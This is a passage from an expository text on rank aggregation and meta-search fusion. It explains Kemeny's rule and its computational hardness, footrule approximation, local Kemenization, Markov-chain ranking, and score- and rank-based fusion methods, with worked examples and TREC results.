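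*Learning to Rank By Aggregating Expert Preferences* (Volkovs, Larochelle and Zemel, 2012) gives a three-step method. It first turns each engine's list into a table that records which page the engine placed above which and, in some versions, by how much. It then reduces each table to three numbers per page. Finally, it adds up these numbers using separate weights for each engine, includes an adjustment for pages the engine did not list, and sorts the pages by their totals. With 21 engines, the method has only 84 weights and adjustments to learn.

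Training adjusts these values to improve normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that gives more credit for relevant pages the higher they appear. If every engine ranked every page, the three numbers would depend only on the page's position in the engine's list. The trained method would then be a scoring rule like Borda's, except that each engine would have its own points for each position. It would therefore violate IIA, as Borda's rule does.

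Volkovs and colleagues tested the method on two public data sets. MQ2007-agg has 1,692 queries, 69,623 documents and 21 engines, and MQ2008-agg has 784 queries, 15,211 documents and 25 engines. Assessors had marked each document as irrelevant, relevant or highly relevant. The researchers trained on 60 percent of the queries, used 20 percent to choose settings and tested on the rest, with five different splits. The table gives NDCG out of 100 for the first result and the first five results. Reciprocal rank fusion, the best of the untrained methods, scores a document by summing 1/(constant + rank) over the lists.

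| Method | MQ2007-agg, first result | MQ2007-agg, first five | MQ2008-agg, first result | MQ2008-agg, first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda's rule | 19.0 | 21.9 | 23.7 | 37.1 |
| Condorcet (pairwise wins) | 37.3 | 38.7 | 35.7 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 41.9 | 43.1 | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Trained method | 46.3 | 47.0 | 42.8 | 50.7 |

Most of the gain came from distinguishing between the engines. When Volkovs and colleagues added the engines' tables together before training, so that the program could not tell which engine had ranked what, the trained method did only about as well as reciprocal rank fusion. They also show a query with eight documents, of which only one was relevant. Most engines favoured four of the irrelevant documents, and reciprocal rank fusion put those four on top, while the trained method put the relevant document first. They chose this query as an illustration,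 but they report that both data sets contain a number of others like it.

The method also worked with human judges. In a crowdsourcing data set from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, 762 workers judged whether documents were relevant, and experts checked some of the answers. Majority vote scored 59 for the first result, a trained method that pooled all the workers scored 70, and one that learned separately about the roughly 20 most active workers scored 83.

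Wang, Chen and Hassoun (2026), in *MS-AGG*, apply the approach to chemistry, where the correct answer is less open to dispute than the relevance of a web page. Several programs rank candidate molecules by how well they match a mass spectrum, a pattern of fragment masses that a laboratory instrument records, and only one molecule is correct. In one test, with candidates that shared the same chemical formula, the best single program ranked the right molecule first 35.9 percent of the time, and the trained method 47.0 percent. The trained method had information that the single program lacked, such as comparisons with reference spectra, but in all five test settings it also beat Borda's rule, reciprocal rank fusion and other fixed rules, which combined the same kinds of information.

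Wang and colleagues also trained a simpler model to label each candidate as right or wrong, rather than to rank the right one above the others. It reached 40.4 percent in the same test, so the training goal mattered as well as the use of known answers.

The main drawback is the cost of the examples. *A Survey on Rank Aggregation* (2024) finds that supervised methods generally do better when they have high-quality training data, but that collecting and labelling it is expensive. A trained method also needs the same engines to appear repeatedly, because what it learns about one engine gives no information about a new one.

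## Web meta-search as agreement between engines

A trained method needs queries with known answers, but a meta-search engine on the open Web also has to answer queries that no assessor has seen. Dwork and colleagues, who applied Kemeny's rule to Web search in 2001, used no relevance judgements. They looked for the ranking that contradicts the engines' lists as little as possible, and scored each method by how much its output contradicted those lists. It is unclear whether they also assumed a true order, because one passage of their paper relies on that assumption and another avoids it.

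### A "correct" ordering and the opinion of users

Dwork and colleagues rely on a true order only in one short passage, where they suppose that each list is a noisy copy of an underlying ordering, which they call "correct" in quotation marks. They cite Young for the result that Kemeny's rule then gives the maximum likelihood estimate of that ordering. They also justify the rule with Young and Levenglick's axioms, which do not assume a true order. They weight all engines equally and do not use the noise model to estimate how often each engine errs.

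Dwork and colleagues say a page has spammed an engine if the engine ranks it too highly, compared with other pages, in the view of a typical user. They point out that this definition does not assume "the existence of an absolute ordering" of pages by their true value. Users decide what a page is worth, and they may disagree with each other or even be inconsistent themselves. A meta-search engine can't poll users about every query, so Dwork and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that for any two pages, most of the engines that rank both put them in the same order as most human evaluators would.

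The noise model and the spam assumption interpret a majority cycle differently. Suppose the votes in Condorcet's 60-voter cycle came from engines. Under the noise model, there is a true order, so at least one majority is mistaken, and Kemeny's rule reverses the narrowest, a over b. Under the spam assumption, no majority is mistaken. Most users do favour a over b, b over c, and c over a, so the output b, c, a is a compromise that overrules most users on a and b. The lists are still evidence about something outside the engines, the majority opinion of users, but that opinion may not form an order.

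### Why Kemeny's rule is hard to compute

*Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) represents the problem as a graph, with an arrow from x to y whenever a majority ranks x above y, weighted by the margin. An output order's total disagreement with the input rankings is the sum of the weights of the arrows it contradicts, plus an amount that is the same for every order. Applying Kemeny's rule therefore means finding the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose reversal leaves no cycle. This is the feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard.

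This alone does not make Kemeny's rule hard for a handful of engines, since a few lists might produce only simple networks of arrows. Dwork and colleagues proved that four lists are enough to encode any network. Take three items with arrows from a to b, b to c, and c to a. Split each arrow in two by adding a midpoint: u between a and b, v between b and c, and w between c and a. Then write four lists:

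| List | Order |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, u, b, v, c, w |
| 2 | c, w, b, v, a, u |
| 3 | w, a, u, b, v, c |
| 4 | v, c, u, b, w, a |

Lists 1 and 2 put each original item just before the midpoint of its outgoing arrow. Lists 3 and 4 put it just after the midpoint of its incoming arrow. Within each pair of lists, the groups appear in opposite orders, so their other comparisons cancel. Six pairs have a majority of three to one, forming the cycle a, u, b, v, c, w and back to a, and the other nine pairs tie. The same construction works for a network of any size, and splitting the arrows doesn't change how many of them an order must contradict. A fast method for four lists would therefore solve the feedback arc set problem quickly. Adding a list and its reverse changes no margin, so the result extends to every larger even number of lists. (Peters notes that Biedl and colleagues corrected a minor error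 in the proof in 2009.)

With two lists, each is itself a Kemeny ranking. Dwork and colleagues left the case of three lists open, and it stayed open for 25 years. Odd numbers of lists are harder to analyse because no pair of items can tie, so the majority graph has an arrow between every two items. In July 2026 Peters proved that finding a Kemeny ranking is also NP-hard for three lists, using a construction found by the OpenAI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, and formalised its correctness in the Lean proof checker. Madarasi (2026) independently proved the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*.

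Madarasi also shows that the problem is easy if more than two-thirds of the rankings agree on each pair, because the majorities then form an order, which is the only Kemeny ranking. They can't form a cycle because a single ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so the three can't all exceed two-thirds. For seven engines that rank the same pages, the problem is easy if at least five agree on each pair, but it can be hard if some pairs split four to three. Many practical cases are much easier than the worst case. Ali and Meila compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms for Kemeny's rule and found that the right choice depends on how strongly the rankings agree, for which they propose a quick test.

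### The footrule approximation

Dwork and colleagues approximate Kemeny's rule by replacing the Kendall tau distance with the Spearman footrule distance, which is easier to minimise. The footrule distance between two rankings is the total number of places the items move. If the ranking a, b, c becomes c, a, b, then a and b each move one place and c moves two, so the footrule distance is 4. The Kendall tau distance is 2, because the rankings order a and c differently, and also b and c. Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that the footrule distance is always at least the Kendall tau distance and at most twice it.

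Finding the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance is an assignment problem. Putting a page in position p adds the sum, over the lists, of the distance between p and the page's position in each list. This sum doesn't depend on where the other pages go, so a standard matching algorithm can find the ranking in reasonable time. For a single page, the sum is smallest at the page's median position. If three engines rank a page 1st, 40th and 42nd, its median position is 40th, so one engine's error has little effect.

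The resulting ranking has at most twice as many disagreements as Kemeny's. Let S be the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance and T the Kemeny ranking. Then

K(S) ≤ F(S) ≤ F(T) ≤ 2K(T),

where each term is a total over all the lists. The first and last steps use the Diaconis and Graham bounds, and the middle one holds because S minimises F. Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Differentially Private Algorithms for Rank Aggregation*, still use the footrule in this way, to combine users' rankings while limiting what the output reveals about any one user.

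A factor-of-two guarantee is useful only when the lists already agree fairly well. In Condorcet's 60-voter cycle, the Kemeny ranking b, c, a contradicts 76 of the 180 pairwise votes, so the guarantee allows up to 152. The worst of the six orders, a, c, b, contradicts only 104, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The same happens whenever the best order contradicts at least a third of the pairwise votes, because the worst order is always the best one reversed and so contradicts at most two-thirds of them.

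It also requires complete lists. When lists are partial, minimising the footrule distance is itself NP-hard. Dwork and colleagues therefore divide each position by the length of its list, a method they call scaled footrule aggregation. This treats fifth place out of 100 as equivalent to 21st out of 420, and last place out of 100 as equivalent to last out of 420, although an engine that returns only its top 100 has in effect ranked its 100th page above everything it left out.

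### The extended Condorcet criterion and local Kemenization

Dwork and colleagues fight spam with the extended Condorcet criterion, which they credit to Truchon. If the items can be split into two groups so that each item in the first beats each item in the second by a majority, the output must rank the whole first group above the second. Under their assumption about users, a page that has spammed fewer than half the engines loses to every good page by a majority, so any rule that meets the criterion ranks it below them. If a page has spammed most of the engines, they think no way of combining the lists helps.

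Kemeny's rule meets the criterion, and so does a locally Kemeny optimal ranking, which is much easier to compute. A ranking is locally Kemeny optimal if swapping two adjacent pages never reduces the total Kendall distance. In other words, no page stands immediately below one that a majority ranks lower. This resembles the condition on neighbours in Young and Levenglick's theorem.

Local Kemenization turns any initial ranking into a locally optimal one. It takes the pages in their initial order, adds each one to the bottom of a new list, and moves it up as long as a majority of engines rank it above the page directly over it.

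| Engines | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, d, c, s |
| 1 | b, a, d, c, s |
| 2 | s, a, c, b, d |

Borda's rule gives a 17 points, b 12, s 8, c 7 and d 6. The spam page comes third, although three engines put it last. Local Kemenization starts from the Borda ranking:

1. Page a goes in first, and b stays below it because four engines put a higher.
2. Page s stays at the bottom, because three engines put b above it.
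3. Page c passes s by three to two, then stops below b, which three engines put above c.
4. Page d passes s and then c, both by three to two, and stops below b, which all five engines put above d.

The result is a, b, d, c, s, with 13 pairwise disagreements compared with 16 for the Borda ranking. The procedure reverses the initial order of two pages only if a majority supports the change, so the total distance never rises.

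In this example the result is also the Kemeny ranking, because the majorities form an order. When they form a cycle, the procedure can stop at a poor ranking. In Condorcet's 60-voter case, suppose the initial ranking is c, a, b. Majorities put c above a and a above b, so the procedure changes nothing. But c, a, b agrees with 86 of the pairwise votes, against 104 for the Kemeny ranking. If there is a true order and voters judge each pair correctly with probability 0.6, the Kemeny ranking is about 1,500 times as probable as c, a, b. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a locally optimal ranking can be arbitrarily far from the best. Local Kemenization makes sense as a way to respect clear majorities, but not as a substitute for the maximum likelihood estimate.

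Its protection against spam is also weaker on real lists, because only the engines that returned both pages count toward a majority on their order. If a page has spammed one engine and no other engine has it in its top 100, only the spammed engine ranks it against other pages, so no majority would move it down. Two-thirds of the pages in the experiment appeared in only one list. If these pages are spread evenly among the engines, about two-thirds of the pairs in a typical list include at least one of them, and a single engine decides the order of those pairs.

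### Ranking pages with a Markov chain

Dwork and colleagues also propose four methods based on Markov chains, random processes whose next step depends only on the current state. Here the states are pages. In the fourth method, MC4, the process at page P picks another page Q at random from all the pages that the engines returned. If a majority of the engines that ranked both put Q higher, the process moves to Q; otherwise it stays at P. MC4 ranks pages by the long-run share of time the process spends on them, which is larger for pages that are hard to beat.

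Suppose majorities prefer a to b and d, b to c and d, c to a, and d to c. The chain can then move from a only to c, from b only to a, from c to b or d, and from d to a or b. In the long run it spends 40 percent of its time at a, 30 percent at b, 20 percent at c and 10 percent at d. Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise wins and losses, would tie a with b and c with d. MC4 separates them because its ranking also depends on which pages each one beat. It ranks c above d even though a majority prefers d, so local Kemenization would swap them. If one page beats all the others, the chain can't leave it, and MC4 ranks that page first, removes it and starts again with the rest.

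The other chains use the lists more directly. MC1 moves to a random page among all those that some engine ranked at least as high as the current one. MC2 first picks one of the lists containing the current page, then a page ranked at least as high in that list. MC3 picks a list the same way, then any page in it, and moves only if that page is ranked higher, so it is related to Borda's rule. Dwork and colleagues could not explain why the chains performed well and left that question for later work.

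### The experiment

Dwork and colleagues compared the methods on lists from seven engines, Altavista, Alltheweb, Excite, Google, Hotbot, Lycos and Northernlight. Their printed list of queries has 37 entries, though they mention 38. The table gives the average distance between each method's output and the engines' lists, where zero means complete agreement.

| Method | Kendall | Kendall after local Kemenization | Footrule | Scaled footrule |
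|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda's rule | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.353 | 0.440 |
| Scaled footrule aggregation | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.168 | 0.137 |
| MC1 | 0.133 | 0.130 | 0.216 | 0.292 |
| MC2 | 0.131 | 0.128 | 0.213 | 0.287 |
| MC3 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.186 | 0.239 |
| MC4 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.151 | 0.181 |

The Kendall column gives the share of page pairs in an engine's list that the combined ranking reverses. Borda's rule reversed 22.1 percent of them and MC4 reversed 10.5 percent. Dwork and colleagues conclude that MC4 beat every other method, but scaled footrule aggregation did better on the scaled footrule distance, which it is designed to minimise. The table doesn't include an exact Kemeny ranking, so we can't tell from it how close MC4 came to the smallest possible Kendall distance.

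These figures measure agreement with the input lists, not relevance. If all seven engines returned the same useless pages in the same order, a method that copied them would get the best possible score, zero. A low Kendall distance indicates accuracy only if the lists are independent, noisy copies of one true order, which the experiment doesn't test. The distances also cover only pairs of pages that some engine ranked together. Seven lists of 100 contain at most 34,650 such pairs, while 420 pages form about 88,000, so at least 60 percent of the pairs never affect the score.

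Borda's rule may have done poorly because it favoured pages that several engines had found. One proposal for partial lists, which Dwork and colleagues discuss, shares the leftover points equally among the unlisted pages. With 420 pages, an engine's first result gets 419 points, its 100th gets 320, and each page it doesn't list gets 159.5. A page ranked 100th by two engines and unlisted by the other five then totals 1,437.5 points, while a page ranked first by one engine and unlisted by the other six totals 1,376. Every page that two or more engines return thus finishes above every page that only one returns, which contradicts many of the orderings inside the lists. Dwork and colleagues don't say whether they scored Borda's rule this way. If they did, favouring the shared pages worsened its result, but those pages may well be more relevant, and only tests against human labels can settle whether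 they are.

Their evidence on spam, which they call anecdotal, does involve an outside standard, their own opinion of which pages ranked too high. For three queries they chose nine pages that had, in their view, spammed at least two engines. One of them, www.lucky-bamboo.com, ranked 4th, 41st and 43rd on three engines but 144th under scaled footrule aggregation and 63rd under MC4, both with local Kemenization. However, combining lists that barely overlap pushes most pages down, because seven engines may each have a different page in tenth place and the combined ranking can put only one of them there. A useful page could fall in the same way, but the comparison includes no useful pages.

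In another test, Dwork and colleagues used the same methods for queries of several words. Google returned only pages that contained every word, so it gave very few results. They instead searched for each pair of words and aggregated the lists, which meant six searches for the names of four cities in Tamil Nadu. They found the combined results much more informative. But a list for two of the cities may be a good answer to its own query, so its differences from the other five lists need not be errors. The method makes more sense as a compromise between partial descriptions of what the user wants.

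### Grading engines by the consensus

Dwork and colleagues suggest comparing search engines by aggregating their lists for a query and ranking the engines by their distance from the result. They call the best engine the "least noisy expert", again using the language of error. This works if the engines err independently around a true order, because an accurate engine will then tend to be close to the consensus. If engines share errors, it can fail badly. Suppose the true order is a, b, c. One engine returns it, while two others that use the same index both return c, b, a. The consensus is then c, b, a, and the only accurate engine ranks last.

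Aslam and Savell, in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems*, found a similar problem in real evaluations. They examined a method by Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan that grades search systems without human judgements, by pooling the systems' top documents and labelling some of them relevant at random. Its grades correlated with the official ones from TREC, but it consistently placed the best systems among the poor ones. Aslam and Savell then graded each system by how many documents it shared, on average, with the others. In five TREC evaluations, the correlation between the two methods' grades was between 0.92 and 0.98, so they concluded that both measured "popularity" rather than performance. Popularity was still somewhat informative, as its correlation with the official scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.78. The best systems appeared to retrieve different documents from the rest,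 and both methods gave them lower grades for it.

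## Fusion methods tested against relevance judgements

Dwork and colleagues measured agreement with the engines' lists, not relevance. Researchers in information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search, instead test methods against relevance judgements, and a good method puts the documents that assessors labelled relevant near the top. These researchers call combining result lists "fusion". Some fusion methods use only ranks, and others also use the scores by which engines order their results.

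In *Preference Relations Based Unsupervised Rank Aggregation for Metasearch*, Desarkar, Sarkar and Mitra scored a range of methods on four data sets, using both Kendall tau distance and measures based on relevance labels. Methods with a low Kendall tau distance did badly on the relevance measures, and vice versa. Desarkar and colleagues conclude that Kendall tau distance may not be a suitable test of meta-search methods.

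### Average precision

Suppose three engines rank the same five documents, and an assessor has labelled a and b relevant and the other three irrelevant.

| Position | Engine 1 | Engine 2 | Engine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | d |
| 2 | a | c | c |
| 3 | d | b | b |
| 4 | e | d | a |
| 5 | c | e | e |

The precision of a list at a given rank is the share of documents from the top down to that rank that are relevant. Average precision is the mean of the precisions at the ranks of the relevant documents. Engine 2 ranks the relevant documents a and b first and third, where the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, so its average precision is 0.83. Engine 1 scores 1 because it puts both relevant documents on top. Engine 3 scores 0.42, the average of 1/3 and 2/4. A relevant document that an engine fails to return counts as zero. Mean average precision (MAP) is the average of these scores over a set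 of queries, so if Engine 2 scores 0.50 on a second query, its MAP over the two queries is 0.67.

Mistakes near the top of a ranking lower average precision the most. If Engine 2 swapped a and c, its average precision would fall to 0.58, but if it swapped d and e, its score would stay the same. Kendall tau distance counts either swap as one disagreement.

The labels also say much less than a complete true order would. They put a and b above c, d and e, but they don't order the documents within either group, so 12 of the 120 possible orders get a perfect score. Information retrieval does assume a correct answer, but a coarser one than Condorcet's. (It also treats the labels as correct, although assessors sometimes disagree.)

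### Adding scores

*Models for Metasearch*, by Aslam and Montague, describes two simple methods that Fox and Shaw proposed in the early 1990s. Both first rescale each engine's scores to run from 0 to 1. CombSUM then adds up a document's scores, counting zero for any engine that did not return it. CombMNZ multiplies that sum by the number of engines that returned the document. If only one engine returns document A, with a score of 0.9, and two engines return document B, each with a score of 0.4, CombSUM ranks A higher (0.9 to 0.8) but CombMNZ ranks B higher (1.6 to 0.9). The usual argument for the multiplication, from a 1997 paper by Lee, is that engines tend to find many of the same relevant documents but different irrelevant ones. Aslam and Montague found CombMNZ more effective and used it as their baseline.

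Arrow's theorem applies to functions that combine several rankings into one. Methods that add scores fall outside it because two sets of scores can produce identical rankings but different totals. If all engines scored documents on one common scale, adding the scores would meet close counterparts of all five of Arrow's conditions. The totals always give an order, a document that every engine scores higher gets a higher total, no engine always prevails, and the order of x and y depends only on the scores of x and y.

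Different engines' scores, like different people's satisfaction, are hard to compare, since one engine may report probabilities and another numbers in the hundreds. Fusion methods therefore rescale the scores, which brings back the dependence on other documents.

| Document | Engine A's score | Engine B's score |
|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 20 |
| y | 6 | 70 |
| z | 2 | 80 |

The standard method subtracts an engine's lowest score from each of its scores and divides by the range. Engine A's scores become 1 for x, 0.5 for y and 0 for z, and Engine B's become 0, 0.83 and 1. Document y beats x by 1.33 to 1 in total. If Engine B had given z a score of 270 instead of 80, its rescaled score for y would fall to 0.2 and x would beat y by 1 to 0.7, even though neither engine had changed its ranking or its original scores for x and y.

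Someone who treats scores as evidence of relevance need not object to this in principle, because z's score helps to show what scale Engine B uses, but one extreme score is poor evidence of a scale. Montague and Aslam, in *Relevance Score Normalization for Metasearch*, tested two alternatives that depend less on extremes. The first shifts the lowest score to 0 and makes the scores add up to 1, and the second gives them a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With CombSUM, the second almost always did significantly better than the standard method. With CombMNZ, the first almost always improved results, but the second did very badly. It makes about half the scores negative, and multiplying a negative total by the number of engines that returned a document pushes widely returned documents down.

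Both alternatives use statistics from the whole list, so z can still affect x and y. A conversion from score to probability of relevance, fixed in advance from past queries, would avoid that.

### Bayes-fuse

Many engines don't provide their scores, so Aslam and Montague also developed methods that need only ranks. Borda-fuse applies Borda's rule and divides each engine's leftover points equally among the documents that engine did not return. On the three lists above, it gives a and b 8 points each, d 7, c 6 and e 1.

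Bayes-fuse instead estimates the odds that a document is relevant, given its rank rᵢ in each engine's list. By Bayes' rule, these odds are

(Pr[r₁, …, rₙ | relevant] × Pr[relevant]) ÷ (Pr[r₁, …, rₙ | irrelevant] × Pr[irrelevant]).

Aslam and Montague then assume that, once we know whether a document is relevant, its rank in one list is independent of its rank in the others. Each joint probability becomes a product with one factor per engine. The overall odds of relevance are the same for every document, so they don't affect the order. Taking logarithms leaves

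score(d) = sum over engines of log(Pr[rᵢ | relevant] ÷ Pr[rᵢ | irrelevant]).

The probabilities come from past queries with known relevance labels. Estimating them separately for each rank would take too much data, so Aslam and Montague group ranks into ranges such as 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and 31 to 100. For inq102, the best system in TREC 3, about 74 percent of the documents in the first five places were relevant, or odds of 2.9 to 1. The odds were about 0.76 to 1 for places 31 to 100 and about 0.055 to 1 for places 501 to 1,000. The odds of relevance were therefore about 53 times as high in the top five as below place 500.

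For the five-document lists, suppose each past query had two relevant documents out of five. Engine 1 put 80 percent of the relevant documents in its top two places, and Engines 2 and 3 each put 50 percent there. Irrelevant documents filled the rest of the top two places, so the ratio for Engine 1 is 6 for a top-two place and 0.23 for a lower one. For each of the others it is 1.5 and 0.75. Document a is in the top two for Engines 1 and 2, so its odds are multiplied by 6 × 1.5 × 0.75 = 6.75. The figures for b, c, d and e are 3.4, 0.52, 0.26 and 0.13, so the output order is a, b, c, d, e. Engine 1 placed d third and c last, but this does not affect their scores because both places fall in the same range.

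The method resembles the optimal weighted vote, since each engine contributes the logarithm of an odds ratio, but an engine's influence varies with the position it gives the document. The method needs only the fact of whether each document is relevant, not a complete true order. Because each document gets its own score, the combined ranking can't contain cycles.

### Condorcet-fuse and its answer to Arrow

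Montague and Aslam's *Condorcet Fusion for Improved Retrieval* describes Condorcet-fuse, which uses an ordinary sorting program to order documents by majority comparison. Whenever the program compares two documents, it puts first the one that more engines rank higher. Sorting 420 documents takes a few thousand comparisons, whereas checking every pair would take about 88,000.

In the example, majorities put b above a, a above c and d, b above d, d above c, c above b, and all four above e. So a, b, c and d form one cyclic group, in which a chain of majorities leads from any document to any other. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, picks a document at random, places those that beat it above and the rest below, and then repeats this within each part. If it picks d first, a and b go above and c and e below, and the result is b, a, d, c, e, but a different first pick can give a different order.

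| Method | Output | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-fuse | a, b, c, d, e | 1.00 |
| Condorcet-fuse, half the time | b, a, d, c, e | 1.00 |
| Condorcet-fuse, a quarter of the time | a, d, c, b, e | 0.75 |
| Condorcet-fuse, a quarter of the time | c, b, a, d, e | 0.58 |

Montague and Aslam acknowledge that social choice theorists treat cycles as a paradox, and they mention Arrow's theorem in this connection. They reply that a method that can't produce cycles ignores real complexity in the votes, and that meta-search can treat the documents in a cycle as tied. They prove that cyclic groups can always be ordered, since every document in a higher group beats or ties every document in a lower one, and that every output of Condorcet-fuse respects this order. They consider the order inside a group "only of secondary importance". Aslam writes in lecture slides, also titled *Models for Metasearch*,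 that any ordering consistent with the majorities between neighbours "will do".

Declaring cycles to be ties produces a proper ranking, but the rule then violates IIA, which is consistent with Arrow's theorem. In the cyclic profile P from the discussion of Arrow's conditions, a and c would tie. In profile Q, c would finish above a, even though every voter orders a and c as in P.

It can also violate unanimity. Suppose three engines return w, x, y, z; x, y, z, w; and y, z, w, x. All three put y directly above z, but majorities rank w above x, x above y, y above z and z above w, so y and z would tie. The actual output depends on the sorting method. Insertion sort, which adds documents one at a time, can return z, w, x, y. Quicksort can't make this mistake when the number of engines is odd. To put z above y, it would need a pivot that z beats and y doesn't, but every engine that ranks z above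 the pivot also ranks y above it.

Treating cycles as ties is easier to defend when rankings are judged against relevance labels than against a complete true order, because two relevant documents really are tied. But a cycle is not evidence that its documents are equally relevant. In the example, a and b are relevant, c and d are not, and all four are in the same cycle.

This matters more when the groups are large, and Montague and Aslam report that standard test collections tend to produce large ones. The order inside a group then makes up much of the output. Quicksort helps because a document that beats most of its group is likely to beat the one quicksort picks first, and so to end up near the top, roughly as it would under Copeland's rule. Montague and Aslam think this is probably an important reason for their method's good results, which is hard to reconcile with their view that order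 inside a cycle matters little.

### Reciprocal rank fusion

*Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods* (Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher, 2009) describes a method that was meant as a simple baseline for more sophisticated methods but beat them. Reciprocal rank fusion gives a document 1/(k + r) points for rank r in a list, with k = 60, and adds up the points across lists. In the example, document a gets 1/62 + 1/61 + 1/64, or 0.04815, b gets 0.04814, d 0.04789, c 0.04764 and e 0.04639. The output is therefore a, b, d, c, e, with an average precision of 1.

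On lists this short, the method is almost the same as Borda's rule. On long lists, it differs mainly by giving more weight to places near the top. With k = 60, a document loses about six times as many points by falling from 1st to 10th as by falling from 100th to 109th. The constant k limits how far one outlier engine can lift a document by ranking it first. In a pilot test, MAP was 0.207 with k = 0, 0.215 with k = 60 and 0.210 with k = 500, so the exact value isn't critical. If a document gets no points from an engine that didn't return it, the constant also favours documents that several engines return. With k = 60, a document that two engines rank 61st beats one that a single engine ranks first and the other doesn't return.

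Cormack and colleagues conjecture that reciprocal rank fusion does better than Condorcet-fuse because majority voting lets many weak preferences overrule a few strong ones. This happens in the example, where Engines 2 and 3 both put c one place above b and outvote Engine 1, which puts b first and c last. Reciprocal rank fusion puts b above c. Like Borda's rule, it does this by using the positions of other documents, so it violates IIA.

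The lists were invented to contain a cycle, so they can't show which method is better in practice.

### The TREC experiments

Most fusion experiments take their ranked lists and relevance judgements from TREC, where each system submits up to 1,000 documents for each query. Aslam and Montague used four data sets in all their papers. The fourth is a subset of TREC 5 for which Vogt chose systems that differed from each other and queries with many relevant documents.

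| Data set | Systems | Queries | Average MAP of the systems | Best MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 3 | 40 | 50 | 0.257 | 0.423 |
| TREC 5 | 61 | 50 | 0.190 | 0.317 |
| TREC 9 | 105 | 50 | 0.144 | 0.352 |
| Vogt subset | 10 | 10 | 0.288 | 0.395 |

To test Condorcet-fuse, Montague and Aslam fused the lists of randomly chosen sets of two, four, six and so on up to twelve systems, and recorded the MAP of each fused list. They used 200 random sets of each size, though the Vogt subset has only 45 possible pairs. They compared methods with a sign test, which counts how often one method beats the other and calculates how likely such a lopsided count would be if both were equally good. This gave 22 comparisons with each rival method, six on each of the full data sets and four on the Vogt subset.

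Condorcet-fuse beat Borda-fuse significantly in all 22 comparisons. It lost to CombMNZ in all six comparisons on TREC 3 but won 14 of the other 16, even though CombMNZ used scores and Condorcet-fuse used only ranks. It did better than the best single system in each set in 19 of 22 comparisons, 12 of them significantly. It was significantly worse than the best system when fusing two or four systems from TREC 9, where system quality varied widely. These significance levels slightly overstate the evidence because the 200 sets share the same queries and many of the same systems. They show that one method reliably beats another on a given collection, but not that it would do so on new queries.

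Bayes-fuse beat the best input system on every data set except TREC 9, and beat CombMNZ on half of them. Its best results came on the Vogt subset, where the systems differ most and the independence assumption is most plausible.

Cormack and colleagues later fused submitted runs from three of these collections and from the TREC 2004 Robust track. The table gives MAP.

| Collection | Best single system | Condorcet-fuse | CombMNZ | Reciprocal rank fusion |
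|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 3 | 0.423 | 0.426 | 0.438 | 0.435 |
| TREC 5 | 0.317 | 0.321 | 0.324 | 0.339 |
| TREC 9 | 0.352 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.283 |
| TREC 2004 Robust | 0.359 | 0.365 | 0.358 | 0.369 |

Reciprocal rank fusion beat Condorcet-fuse on all four collections, though by no more than 0.02. On TREC 9, every method scored far below the best system, which used human input. The best fully automatic system there scored 0.280.

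Aslam and Montague also asked how much better any fusion method could do. They imagined an oracle that knows which documents are relevant but can use only documents from the input lists. It must also respect a condition close to Arrow's unanimity, so it can't rank a relevant document above an irrelevant one that all the inputs rank higher. When fusing two TREC 5 systems, this oracle reached about half of a perfect score, and real methods reached about a quarter. The unanimity condition therefore lowers the best achievable score, but existing methods fall short of that score for other reasons.

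### Weights from past precision

The simplest way to use training data is to give better systems more votes. Montague and Aslam weighted each system by its MAP on half the queries and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. They called this a heuristic and did not expect it to be optimal, and it differs from the log-odds weights recommended in theory for independent voters. The weighting still improved Condorcet-fuse significantly in 15 of the 22 comparisons. Weighted Borda-fuse was never worse than the plain version and was far better on TREC 9. In his doctoral thesis, *Metasearch* (2002), Montague lists among his main results that weights based on average performance can improve fusion "dramatically".

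The exception was the Vogt subset, where weights made Condorcet-fuse significantly worse in all four comparisons. The ten systems in that subset are about equally good, so there was little to gain from weighting them, and the weights were probably inaccurate because they came from only five queries.

### When similar systems outvote a better one

Montague and Aslam also fused the best two systems in each data set, then the best three, and so on. On TREC 9, Condorcet-fuse did well with two systems, but its performance dropped sharply when they added the third and stayed low until they added the sixth.

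| Rank in TREC 9 | System | MAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | iit00m | 0.352 |
| 2 | jscbt9wll2 | 0.280 |
| 3 | jscbt9wcl1 | 0.269 |
| 4 | jscbt9wll1 | 0.266 |
| 5 | ric9dpn | 0.262 |

The second, third and fourth systems are all runs from one team at the Justsystem Corporation. Montague and Aslam measured the similarity of two systems as the number of documents both returned divided by the number either returned, averaged over the queries. The three Justsystem runs had an average similarity of 0.789, against 0.162 for all pairs of systems in TREC 9. With three systems in the pool, two near-identical Justsystem runs outvoted the much better iit00m whenever they agreed on the order of a pair of documents. The three Justsystem runs were still a majority in pools of four and five systems, and performance recovered when a sixth system ended that majority. The same effect appeared in TREC 5, where two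 runs from one team had a similarity of 0.856.

Engines that are near-copies of each other break the assumption, shared by Condorcet's model and Bayes-fuse, that voters' errors are independent given the correct answer. Agreement alone does not violate this assumption, since accurate engines often agree because they are right, but near-copies also agree when they are wrong.

Suppose three engines each order a pair of documents correctly 60 percent of the time, a better engine does so 70 percent of the time, and all three disagree with the better one. If the three make independent errors, the odds for their order are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1. This outweighs the better engine's 2.3 to 1 for the opposite order, so the fused ranking should use theirs. If the three are copies of one another, their combined odds are only 1.5 to 1, and the fused ranking should use the better engine's order.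 A majority vote picks the three engines' order in both cases.

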